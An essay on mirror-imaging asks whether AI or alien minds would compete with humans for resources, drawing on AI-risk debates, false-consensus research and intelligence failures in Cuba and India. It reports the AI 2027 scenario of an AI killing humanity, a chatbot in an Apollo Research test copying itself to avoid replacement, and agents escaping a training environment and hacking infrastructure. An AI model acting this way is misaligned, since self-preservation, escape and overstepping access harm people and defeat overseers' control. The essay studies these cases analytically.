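# Mirror-imaging and the assumption that AI or alien minds would compete with us for resources

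## The argument that other minds would compete with us

Many people expect that a powerful artificial intelligence (AI), or an alien species that reached Earth, would want much of what humans want and would fight humans to get it. Invaders who come for Earth's land or water are common in science fiction, and stories about artificial servants that turn on their makers are older than the computer. Over the past two decades, some AI researchers have presented a version of the idea as a serious forecast. Critics reply that the forecasters are mirror-imaging, or assuming without evidence that another mind shares their own goals, fears and ways of reasoning. Mirror-imaging comes from projection, in which people use their own reactions to estimate someone else's. A forecast that began as projection can still turn out to be true, so this criticism alone doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

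The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would be dangerous to build machines that are far smarter than people and have a drive to preserve themselves. "It's like creating a competitor to humanity that is smarter than us," he said (reported in Fortune, 2025).

*AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of such competition. The psychologist Steven Pinker opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay against such forecasts, with the scenario's darker ending. An AI named Consensus-1 spends about three months expanding around human settlements, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, when the remaining humans get too much in its way, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

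The prediction breaks down into five steps:

1. The other mind has goals of its own.
2. Those goals call for more resources.
3. The resources are scarce, and humans need them too.
4. Taking the resources pays better than sharing them, trading for them or going elsewhere.
5. Nothing else that the mind values holds it back.

The sections that follow test these steps and refer to them by number. All five apply to Consensus-1. It has a programme of its own (step 1) that needs factories and power (step 2) on land where people live (step 3). For three months it is easier to build around the people, but after that it is not (step 4). Consensus-1 does not care enough about them to stop (step 5).

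The conclusion depends on all five steps, so it is easier to doubt than any one of them. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 33% of the time. At 95% each, the figure would be 77%. These numbers are only illustrations, and they apply to a single mind, while the world may contain thousands of AI systems. The more systems there are, the more likely it is that all five steps hold for at least one, though copies of one system would tend to pass or fail together. Disaster could also happen in ways the argument doesn't cover. For example, a mind might attack because it fears humans will switch it off, or a person might use an obedient machine to kill.

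### Goals and scarcity

The word "goal" in step 1 can have a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, a system has a goal if its behaviour steers towards some outcome despite obstacles. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the goal of winning in this sense. It did not enjoy chess or wish to prove itself, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

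Some researchers require much more than that before they will say a mind has goals of its own. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, presents the view of the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. He works in the enactive approach, a research programme that explains thinking through the way living things maintain themselves. A cell has to keep rebuilding itself out of matter from its surroundings or it falls apart, so things are good or bad for it. A chatbot's words have no effect on whether the chatbot continues to exist, so on this view nothing is at stake for it. But a machine could drain a river without caring about it, so the thin sense of "goal" is enough to start the five steps even if Di Paolo is right about what caring requires.

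A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. If a woman saves money for a train ticket to visit her brother, the visit is her final goal, or close to it, and the money is an instrumental one. Step 2 can hold with either kind of goal. An agent might want territory for its own sake, as some people seem to, or it might need territory to get something quite different.

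A resource is scarce when the parties together would use more of it than there is, so that one party's use leaves less for others. Scarcity therefore depends on demand as well as supply. If a valley has 100 units of water, and the humans in it would use 60 and the newcomer 30, there is enough for both. But if the newcomer's goal has no upper limit, no finite amount of water is enough. So step 3 depends heavily on the kind of goal behind step 2, particularly on whether it is satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can fully meet it.

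### The charge of projection

Pinker's 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* made the best-known case that forecasts of AI conquest project human motives onto machines. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goals come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Human brains combine reasoning with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because they were produced by natural selection, a competitive process. Forecasters see that humans, the one highly intelligent species they know, exterminated or domesticated other animals, and that technically stronger societies did similar things to weaker ones. They conclude that a smarter machine would do the same to everybody. Pinker answers that they have mistaken "a circuit in the limbic brain of a certain species of primate"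 for the nature of intelligence (the limbic brain is a set of structures that deal with emotion and drives).

It is now common to argue that people who expect AI to compete with us are projecting human traits onto it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, worries that people without a biologist's or psychologist's understanding of goals will project their outlook as evolved creatures onto digital systems. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that AI never needed a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals we set. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, blames the fear on our habit of attributing human emotions and drives to machines that have neither.

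I think Pinker's distinction is correct. If goals are separate from intelligence, then a machine's intelligence gives no reason to expect that it will want to dominate, or that it will want to be kind, moderate, or obedient. The distinction only removes one bad argument for steps 1 and 2.

Pinker also rejects the newer worry that an AI will carry out a goal we gave it too literally, for example by flooding a town when told to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they need an AI smart enough to rearrange the world but not smart enough to understand what its makers meant. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a very capable AI would know exactly what its makers meant, but they worry that it wouldn't care. Pinker's own distinction between beliefs and desires supports their worry, since an AI could understand a wish without wanting to grant it. He also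 replies that engineers test things before they hand over control, and that rates of industrial, domestic and transport deaths in rich countries have fallen by more than 95% since their early twentieth-century highs. That is a real consideration, but it concerns human institutions rather than what the AI would pursue.

The dispute was still going in the autumn of 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He spent much of the reply arguing that intelligence is plainly a quantity that can keep growing, since GPT-6 beats GPT-2 at everything. Alexander is more convincing on that point. But we could know that a system outdoes humans at every task without knowing what it is for. Superior ability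 matters mainly at step 4, because the stronger side loses less in a fight.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang directs the charge of mirror-imaging specifically at the people who run technology companies. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and, to pick more of them, destroys civilisation and turns the Earth's surface into strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies already behave like this, pursuing exponential growth as their single aim, with no thought for the damage and no off switch. He thinks the people who run them sincerely fear AI, and that they "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" when they pictured it. He adds that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time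 on theorems too abstract for humans to follow.

Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that there will never be fusion power plants. That seems right to me as a limited point. If the strawberry AI resembles a start-up, that may explain why Musk thought of it, but it isn't evidence about whether such an AI is possible.

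Chiang's example may also give a little support to the argument that other minds would compete with us. A corporation has no limbic brain. Chiang says the people inside it can step back and ask whether a plan is a good idea, but they don't because the market doesn't reward it. If he has described companies fairly, ruthless expansion can come from a target and weak restraints, even when nobody in the company has a conqueror's temperament. The support is limited because companies consist of humans, and those that don't compete tend to go under. Even the harmless mathematician would need electricity, which people also use.

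### Two claims with one conclusion

Yudkowsky and Soares, who forecast disaster from AI, reject the idea that AIs will resent working without pay and turn on humanity in revenge, although it leads to the same conclusion as their own argument. They call the idea anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, because a machine can be very intelligent without the neural circuitry that produces vengefulness in people. They warn equally against mechanomorphism, the assumption that an AI must behave like a stereotyped simple machine. They expect an AI that is indifferent to humans and kills them "as a side effect or stepping stone" on the way to something else. Pinker accuses those who forecast disaster of reading human psychology into machines, and Yudkowsky and Soares, two leading members of that camp, make the same accusation against other people.

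Both can be right because two different claims lead to the conclusion that an AI would compete with us:

- The resemblance claim: an AI would compete because it is like us, with ambition, fear or a will to live.
- The any-mind claim: an AI would compete whatever it is like, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer obstacles.

The claim that any mind would compete with us for resources rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. In an article in the magazine Skeptic, the author assumes that AI systems probably won't share human aggression or lust for power, but still thinks that a general problem-solver with subtly wrong goals could become an adversary.

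Pinker's point about primates is a good objection to the claim that other minds would compete with us because they would resemble us. It does very little to counter the claim that any mind would compete with us, because that claim doesn't rely on a comparison with primates.

People switch between the resemblance claim and the any-mind claim, sometimes within one conversation. In a July 2025 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, described a chatbot that learned it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another server. He made the resemblance claim when he said, "They want to survive like we do." When Quanta Magazine later asked him whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he instead made the any-mind claim, arguing that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will see that it has to survive to reach the goals we gave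 it. This argument doesn't depend on the agent having a survival instinct.

His example fits the second statement better than the first, and neither very well. The magazine traced the episode to a test by Apollo Research, which examines AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The testers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal of spreading renewable energy at all costs. They had also planted a company email that revealed the coming shutdown and explained how the chatbot might copy itself. A system that wants to live "like we do" would hardly need these prompts. One that treats survival as a means to an assigned goal might act this way, but here the testers had strongly hinted at how to survive.

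The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom the same essay quotes, rejects the any-mind claim. She says that a person asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure nothing can stop the coffee. This works as a counterexample to the idea that intelligence must lead to grabbing resources, but it is weaker as a forecast about AI because it again takes humans as the model, this time in a reassuring direction. People who fetch coffee want many other things, including to behave sanely, and a cup of coffee is an easy goal to satisfy. The example leaves open whether an AI would have other wants or goals that are so easily satisfied. Mitchell does have a point, for which she cites Chiang, about where the picture of the relentless maximiser comes from. Somebody who asserts the any-mind claim can still be projecting by assuming without argument that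 an AI's goals have no upper limit, even if they don't give it human feelings.

### When the prize is not worth the fight

Other sceptics accept that an AI would have goals and want resources, but reject later steps in the argument. Zeljko Svedic, in an essay that was online by May 2015, argued that conflict requires resources that are scarce and worth fighting over. According to World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015), he thought an advanced intellect wouldn't bother with humans, since its goals would probably take it deep into the Arctic and then to the stars. Svedic thus denies steps 3 and 4. Most of the universe's matter and energy is far from us, and a mind that doesn't need breathable air can go and get it.

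*AI 2027* starts from much the same place but ends differently. Consensus-1 also begins with the icecaps and goes around people for a while, but then the trade-off between avoiding people and fighting them changes. An AI would start out on Earth, running in data centres that humans built and on power grids that humans use, and it would need a good deal of material from here before it could leave. If it grew much stronger than its neighbours, fighting them might take so few resources that even a small gain would be worth it. Svedic makes the right comparison, but whether it supports his conclusion depends on quantities he could only guess at.

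World of Weird Things objected instead that Svedic and the alarmists both treat the machine as an entity by itself and leave out the humans who design it. This objection matters for current systems because step 1 depends on how they are made.

Most of the AI systems in dispute today are large language models or are built around one. Such a model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous quantity of writing, most of it by people, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation more probable. The model is then trained on examples of how a helpful assistant answers, and after that through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher score. No one writes a final goal into the code. Any goals the model has come from the text and the scores, and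 its designers have to find out afterwards what they are. Pinker's side is right that natural selection plays no part in this process, but the model learns from billions of pages by people whom natural selection shaped.

On its own, a language model answers and stops. Developers can make it an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. They connect it to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment and run it in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the journalist Jesse Singal describes programmers who now mostly supervise agents, and agents that create subagents. He also writes that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents got out of a training environment that should have kept them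 apart, worked out how to communicate, and then hacked OpenAI's infrastructure and Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI learned of the incident from Hugging Face.

In 2019 Pinker wrote that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab, a claim that now looks outdated. The escape shows that agents can get past barriers that humans put up, which matters for step 4. It is much weaker evidence about their motives, because it leaves open whether the agents were seeking more resources and whether anything they had learned from human writing played a part.

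## How people predict other minds from their own

After an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents, outsiders can see what the agents did but have to guess why. The quickest way for people to guess is to ask why they would have done the same thing themselves. A person who breaks out of confinement usually wants freedom or fears the people in charge, and it takes some effort to remember that a swarm of AI agents may have had neither reason.

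Psychologists have mostly studied this habit in people guessing about other people. According to Leaf Van Boven and colleagues, people first estimate how they would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for the differences they see between themselves and that person. For example, a man guessing whether his sister will enjoy a cable car ride imagines himself in the cabin, notices that he feels fine, remembers that she dislikes high balconies, and lowers his estimate. If he overlooks a difference between them, his estimate reflects his own reaction on that point.

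Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed a more exact account of the adjustment in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*. In their model, people move away from their own view in small jumps. After each jump, they check whether the new estimate could plausibly be the other person's view, and they stop at the first one that passes. Several estimates will usually seem plausible, so people stop on the side of the plausible range closest to their own view.

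### Adjustment that stops too early

To test the model, Epley and colleagues varied how much time and effort people could put into adjusting. In one experiment, 96 University of Chicago students read stories about a man named Tom and then heard messages he had left on an answering machine. In one story, Tom goes to see a comedian. Some students learned that he loved the show and others that he hated it, but they all heard the same message, in which he tells his friend Steve how hilarious the comedian is. The students had to predict whether Steve, who doesn't know if Tom liked the show, would think he was being sarcastic.

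Steve hears the same words in the same flat tone either way, so what the students privately know should not affect their predictions. This knowledge had little effect when they could take their time. Students who knew that Tom had had a bad time expected listeners to hear sarcasm in 50% of the messages, compared with 45% for students who knew that he had enjoyed himself. With three seconds to answer, the figures were 66% and 28%. Hurried students also took longer to predict that the listener would disagree with their own reading (about 1.0 seconds) than that he would share it (about 0.8 seconds). This fits the idea that people start from their own view and need effort to move away from it.

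Offering a prize for accuracy had the opposite effect from haste. The researchers gave 61 students in Vancouver a cup of Coke and a cup of Pepsi, told them which was which, and asked what percentage of people could tell the two apart without being told. Students who weren't offered a prize guessed 64.8% on average, while those who knew that the most accurate guess would win a $50 gift certificate guessed 54.4%. In a separate group that tasted the drinks without knowing which was which, half identified them correctly, the rate expected by chance.

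Another experiment tested the stopping rule directly. One group of Harvard students estimated what percentage of readers would take an ambiguous email as sincere, and a second group gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. Among unhurried students who knew the writer had had a bad experience, the average estimate was 61% and the plausible range was 59% to 73%. Among those who knew the experience had been good, the estimate was 78% and the range was 64% to 78%. Both estimates were at or near the end of the range closest to the students' own reading of the email.

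The most lopsided result came from an experiment in which Cornell students listened to the chorus of Queen's "Another One Bites the Dust" played backwards, which some people hear as "It's fun to smoke marijuana". Of the students told to listen for the phrase, 88% heard it, and none of the others did. Yet those who heard it expected roughly half of their uninformed peers to hear it too. The experiment also tested whether nodding makes people settle on an answer sooner than shaking the head does. The overall pattern matched the prediction, but neither of the two differences that made it up was statistically significant.

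So people can move away from their own view if they have time and a reason to be accurate. Someone imagining an alien invasion has plenty of time, but no correct answer to check the guess against and no reward for being right.

### The false consensus effect

If people start from themselves when they judge others, they should overestimate how many others would act as they do. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice between two options. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks a shopper for an opinion of the store, then reveals that a crew filmed the answer and asks the shopper to sign a release so that it can appear in a television commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, then said what they would do. Those who would sign estimated 75.6% on average, and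 those who would refuse estimated 57.3%. Across the four stories, students who chose the first option estimated on average that 65.7% of their peers would choose it, while students who chose the other estimated 48.5%.

The researchers then asked 80 students to actually walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed thought that 62.2% of their peers would agree, and the 32 who refused thought that 33.0% would agree. The gap was nearly the same among 104 other students who responded to the same request on paper.

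Ross and colleagues also asked the students what they could infer about someone's personality from the choice. Students who had refused to wear the sandwich board drew much stronger conclusions about a person who wore it than about a person who refused. Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. People tend to explain behaviour like their own by the situation, and behaviour unlike their own by something peculiar about the person. If that habit carries over to machines, people will explain an AI's surprising action by its character before they have looked at the circumstances.

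The finding has held up unusually well. In *Many Labs 2*, a project that reran well-known psychology experiments, Klein and colleagues (2018) gave the supermarket story to 7,205 participants. Those who would sign expected 69.2% of others to sign, while those who would refuse expected 43.4%. For a second story, about whether to contest a traffic fine, the corresponding estimates were 72.5% and 48.8% among 7,827 participants. Relative to the spread of answers, both gaps were slightly larger than in 1977. Several other effects the project tested, such as hard-to-read type making people reason more carefully, nearly disappeared.

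Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. *False Consensus Effect*, Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári's overview of later work, describes a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira of lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites. These elites' perceptions of public opinion systematically reflected their own opinions, even though many of their jobs involve knowing what the public thinks.

Ross and colleagues offered several explanations. People mostly spend time with others like themselves, and they find it easier to imagine doing what they would do themselves. They also fill in details that a description leaves out. A student who pictures a friendly interviewer outside the supermarket is more likely to sign and more likely to expect others to sign, because the same imagined scene shapes both answers. Someone making a forecast about an alien or a future AI has far more to fill in,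 because they start with almost no details.

### One's own choice as evidence

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to the word "false" in "false consensus effect." Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, restated an argument he had been making for ten years. Suppose two people each draw one chip from a bag to estimate how many of the chips are blue. The person who draws a blue chip should give a higher estimate than the person who draws a red one. If a single draw made no difference, neither would the next, and a sample of 100,000 would teach them nothing. Dawes argued that a person's own choice is also a sample of one, drawn from the population of people like them, so it would be a mistake to ignore it when predicting what others will choose.

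The size of the effect can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose someone has no idea what share of people would choose A over B, so she treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). She then puts the chance that a random person chooses A at 1/2. If she finds that she herself would choose A, she should weight each possible share p in proportion to p, because p is the probability that she would choose A if that were the true share. Her probability density for the share changes from flat to 2p, and its average is the integral of 2p² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. By the same reasoning, someone who would choose B should estimate that 1/3 of people would choose A, so their estimates differ by 33 percentage points even though neither has made an error.

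The students with the sandwich boards differed by 29 points. Their disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

Dawes also had evidence that projection helps. He and a colleague asked students in Oregon how the majority of students at Berkeley had answered items on a personality questionnaire. The Oregon students' predictions were quite accurate when they expected the majority to have answered as they had, but had no accuracy when they expected the majority to differ from them.

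But people usually know more about others than the uniform prior assumes, and the more they know, the less their own choice should matter. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, accepted Dawes's logic and looked for projection beyond what it allows. They had 122 students at Brown University agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality test and then estimate how many adults would agree. Compared with the real percentages, the students' estimates erred towards their own answers. Warning students about the bias, showing them the correct figure after every estimate, or doing both did not reduce the excess.

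In a later experiment, the students still showed the bias after seeing unanimous answers from 20 randomly chosen people. With a uniform prior and 20 strangers who all chose A, one's own choice should change the estimated share choosing A by only about four points, from 21/23 for someone who chose B to 22/23 for someone who chose A. Dawes was right that people should project their own choices onto others, but Krueger and Clement found that they do it too much.

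A warning can work when people know that their own experience is misleading. *Individual Reasoning* (Spellman, 2011), a chapter for intelligence analysts, whose profession has its own history of mirror-imaging, describes an experiment with anagrams such as FSCAR. People who had earlier seen the answer in a list of words solved the anagram faster, took their speed to mean it was easy, and misjudged how hard others would find it. But people who had seen "scarf" printed beside the anagram knew that their own sense of its difficulty was worthless, so they considered what makes anagrams hard in general and predicted well. Forecasters have to do something similar with a machine or an alien, but without the lifetime of experience that anagram solvers have with words.

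All of this concerns people judging other people. Dawes's argument depends on the other mind coming from the same population as one's own, and the worked example can show how much. Let q be the probability that it does. If it doesn't, one's own choice says nothing about it and the estimate stays at 1/2. The estimate for the other mind is then

q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/2.

For a fellow student, q might be 0.9, which gives an estimate of 0.65, close to the full 2/3. For a mind with a very different origin, q might be 0.1, which gives an estimate of about 0.52. A forecaster who feels certain that such a mind would choose as she would is either relying on something other than her own reaction or making a mistake.

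A larger sample of humans wouldn't help much. Even if every person who ever lived would choose A, so that the 2/3 becomes 1, the estimate for the other mind at q = 0.1 would be only 0.55. Knowing that billions of people want land and safety helps a lot in predicting what the next person wants, but very little in predicting what something that isn't a person wants.

The formula also favors projection because it assumes that an outsider's answers are at worst unrelated to our own. Dawes mentions a 1987 study by Hoch in which MBA students predicted how consumers would answer a survey. The students' own answers ran opposite to the consumers', so using them as a guide would have produced worse predictions than ignoring them.

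The value of q can also differ from one question to the next. A visitor from another planet may need energy as we do but not feel jealousy, so asking whether it is "like us" in general makes little sense. None of these calculations affects the any-mind claim, which doesn't depend on other minds resembling ours.

### Adding motives and taking them away

The anchoring model doesn't fit machines neatly. Epley and colleagues expected it to apply less to members of radically different groups, because people may think their own view is irrelevant or have a stereotype to use instead. Krueger and Clement mention an earlier study in which people over-projected onto the general population and their own gender but not onto groups they didn't belong to. With AI, some people start from themselves and adjust too little, which produces anthropomorphism, while others use the stereotype of a machine, which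 produces mechanomorphism.

In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate anthropomorphism with the covers of old pulp magazines. Bug-eyed monsters carry off beautiful women, though an insect-like alien has no evident reason to find a woman attractive. They say the covers didn't show men carrying off giant insects, and they guess that the illustrators put themselves in the monster's place, felt the attraction, and so never noticed that the monster's attraction was odd.

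Their main example of mechanomorphism is Garry Kasparov. In 1989, when he was world chess champion, an interviewer asked him whether a computer would ever hold the title. He called the idea ridiculous and said that no program would surpass human intelligence, including intuition and imagination. In February 1996 he played an early version of Deep Blue, and in the first game it offered him a pawn that he could easily capture. The sacrifice damaged his pawn structure and opened up the board, but it didn't lead to a forced win. Kasparov had believed that computers couldn't judge such long-term changes. He described the move as "wonderful and extremely human", and he lost the game.

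Deep Blue had nothing like the judgement that Kasparov credited to it. It used a fairly simple formula to score an enormous number of positions every second. It searched so far ahead that the slow consequences of a weak pawn structure showed up in the scores, so it found the move in a way no human could. Kasparov had expected a machine to play like a human who lacked intuition. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is like expecting a robot arm to fail because it has no blood in it.

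They say themselves that their account of Kasparov's thinking is a guess, and he was partly right. After the first game he avoided giving the computer anything concrete to calculate towards, and he won the 1996 match. The best chess programs now combine search with a neural network that evaluates positions without looking ahead, and they play worse without it, so something like intuition helps. But he concluded from the match that he had a few years left, and Deep Blue beat him the next year.

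A system without human motives may still behave as people with those motives do, because another process can produce the same behaviour. People can miss this when they imagine a human without ambition, fear or pride and conclude that such a mind would do nothing until somebody used it. Deep Blue had no ambition and still played to win, though it never tried to acquire a second computer. The absence of human motives neither rules out a behaviour nor gives any reason to expect it.

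People can also make both mistakes at once. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the idea in *The Matrix* that machines would regard human emotion with disgust. The film portrays its machines as unemotional because machines are cold on the outside, yet their disgust is an emotion.

### Machines that talk

Chatbots make people more prone to anthropomorphism because they produce the kind of evidence from which people normally infer a mind. Descartes thought that the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to use words appropriately in any situation, and until recently no machine came close to doing this. In a research review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the sense that somebody is behind fluent, responsive or emotional text. Pareidolia is seeing a face in a cloud or a wall socket.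 People may sense somebody behind the text even when they know it comes from a computer.

People attribute minds to things much simpler than a fluent speaker. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants watched a short animation of triangles and a circle moving around, and described it as a story of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot built on simple tricks, credited it with understanding and empathy, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that this impression soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with modern models. Freire and colleagues reply that a longer-lasting impression may just be a stronger ELIZA effect.

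Justin Barrett, who studies the origins of religious belief, offers one explanation for this readiness to see agents. He thinks evolution left people with an overactive agent detector, because a false alarm does little harm, while failing to notice a predator can be fatal. This would explain why people see agents too often, but not which motives they attribute to them. Those seem more likely to come from projection.

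Culture and wording also have some influence. Spatola and colleagues showed people examples of humans interacting with robots and asked how plausible various interpretations were. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs (the belief that objects or places can have a spirit) were more likely to attribute thought to the robots, but no more likely to attribute emotion. Among Western participants, the pattern was reversed. Phrases such as "ChatGPT says" may also encourage readers to see the program as a speaker who means something, though Freire and colleagues don't claim that grammar causes this. They add that designers often encourage the impression on purpose by giving chatbots names and voices and having them refer to themselves as "I".

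The review also notes that when people attribute a mind to something, they may be attributing agency (planning and self-control) or experience (feelings such as pain and hunger). This distinction matters for predicting conflict because evidence of one isn't evidence of the other. For example, a chatbot's moving description of its fear of death isn't, by itself, evidence that it will plan to avoid death.

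Freire and colleagues wrote a narrative review, and linguistic pareidolia is so far more a name for a pattern than a tested mechanism. They also say that some psychological descriptions of AI may turn out to be correct. Still, the pattern suggests that people probably base their q for a chatbot on how human it sounds, when they should base it on what produced the behaviour they want to predict. The two are hard to separate in a language model, because it learned to sound human from human writing and may have learned more from that writing than how to sound human.

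## Mirror-imaging in intelligence analysis

Mirror-imaging is a practical problem for intelligence analysts, who must predict what a foreign government will do next. They often have good photographs of its weapons but almost no evidence of what its leaders want, and the easiest way to fill that gap is to assume those leaders want what the analysts' own leaders would want. Analysts later learn whether their prediction was right, which seldom happens with guesses about other minds.

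Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), defines mirror-imaging in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) as filling gaps in one's own knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. Analysts do this when they begin a sentence with "if I were running the Indian Government". In 1977, for example, American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed it, reasoning that South Africa had no enemy on whom it could effectively use a bomb. South Africa went on to build six bombs, which it later dismantled.

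Heuer says that mirror-imaging may be all analysts have if they can't find out how the other side thinks, but that they should never put much confidence in the result. He also thinks that such assumptions are hard to dislodge, because analysts tend to form a picture first and then select the evidence that fits. He cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, which found that analysts trusted their broad assumptions about the enemy whenever specific reports of preparations conflicted with them. In 1973, for instance, Israeli analysts believed that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power to control the skies.

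### Cuba, 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its deliveries of military supplies to Cuba. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies approved a special estimate, which concluded that the main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The agencies thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to send medium-range nuclear missiles, although these would give it a considerable military advantage. They thought even a submarine base was more likely. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* gave the risk of American intervention as the reason missiles were unlikely. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

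Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA board responsible for the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He first pointed out how little evidence the board had. Observers in Cuba sent more than a thousand reports in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to strategic missiles, and Kent thought two or three of those should have raised the alarm. None of them arrived before the board finished its work. Without direct evidence, the analysts looked at how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises and how angry Americans were about Castro. They concluded that the Soviet leaders would not take such a risk.

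Some critics told Kent that he should have tried to see the world through Soviet eyes. He replied that this was the first rule of his trade. In his view, the analysts had predicted the American reaction correctly and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had not. Kent thought that Khrushchev's backing down on 28 October in a way vindicated the estimate. "We missed the Soviet decision", he wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

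Kent has a point about precedent, since predicting the Soviet Union's behaviour from its own record is not mirror-imaging. But the record supported the analysts' conclusion only if Soviet leaders judged the danger as Americans did. In the estimate, they wrote that the Soviets "evidently recognize" that an offensive base might provoke an American attack. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), a review of Kent's defence for the CIA's journal, found no sign in that defence that anyone had tested the assumption that Soviet leaders understood American anger. The analysts knew the mood in Washington and expected Khrushchev to know it too. The students who predicted how a listener would hear Tom's answering machine message made a similar mistake.

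Smith, drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and was very worried about losing Cuba to an invasion. He calculated that once the missiles were operational, the Americans would not dare to act. The missiles' value in the wider nuclear competition seems to have been a secondary motive. So the estimate was right that Khrushchev wanted to protect Castro, but wrong about how he would do it. Analysts who assumed that Soviet leaders were simply more aggressive than Americans would have correctly predicted the missiles, but for the wrong reason.

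One person, CIA director John McCone, did predict the missiles. He told a group of the National Security Council on 10 August that the Soviets would take the risk, and he held to this view when early photographs showed nothing. Smith mentions a scholarly study that found no general lesson in his dissent. A general lesson is hard to draw from a single correct guess, but McCone's dissent does show that someone with the same evidence could imagine a less cautious Khrushchev.

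### India, 1998

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, which surprised American intelligence. In 1995 American satellites detected preparations for another test, and the United States persuaded India to call it off. In March 1998 a coalition led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office after promising in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons. A CIA paper of 13 April on the new government's prospects contained almost nothing explicit on nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent, according to Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*. India carried out nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May.

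The CIA's director asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah concluded that both analysts and policymakers had expected the BJP to behave as American politicians would. They assumed that it would drop its campaign promise once it faced the difficulties of governing, and that no government would sacrifice economic benefits by testing. But the BJP intended to keep its promise. Jeremiah thought its leaders were also in a hurry, because their previous government had lasted only 13 days and they now depended on a coalition of 14 parties.

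Mirror-imaging only partly explains why U.S. intelligence failed to predict India's 1998 nuclear tests. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) reports that Indian leaders assured American officials that they were unlikely to act hastily and were still reviewing their security policy. They kept the plan within a small circle and carefully avoided preparations that satellites could easily detect. The American protest in 1995 may have taught them what the satellites could see. Jeremiah blamed American shortcomings and Indian secrecy about equally. He also said that only one analyst was regularly assigned to the task, and he doubted that a warning would have let the United States prevent the tests.

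Still, the analysts could have read the manifesto, and in this case they would have done better to take the other side's stated aims at face value. But in 1976 a group of outsiders had given the CIA much the same advice about the Soviet Union, with poor results.

### Team B

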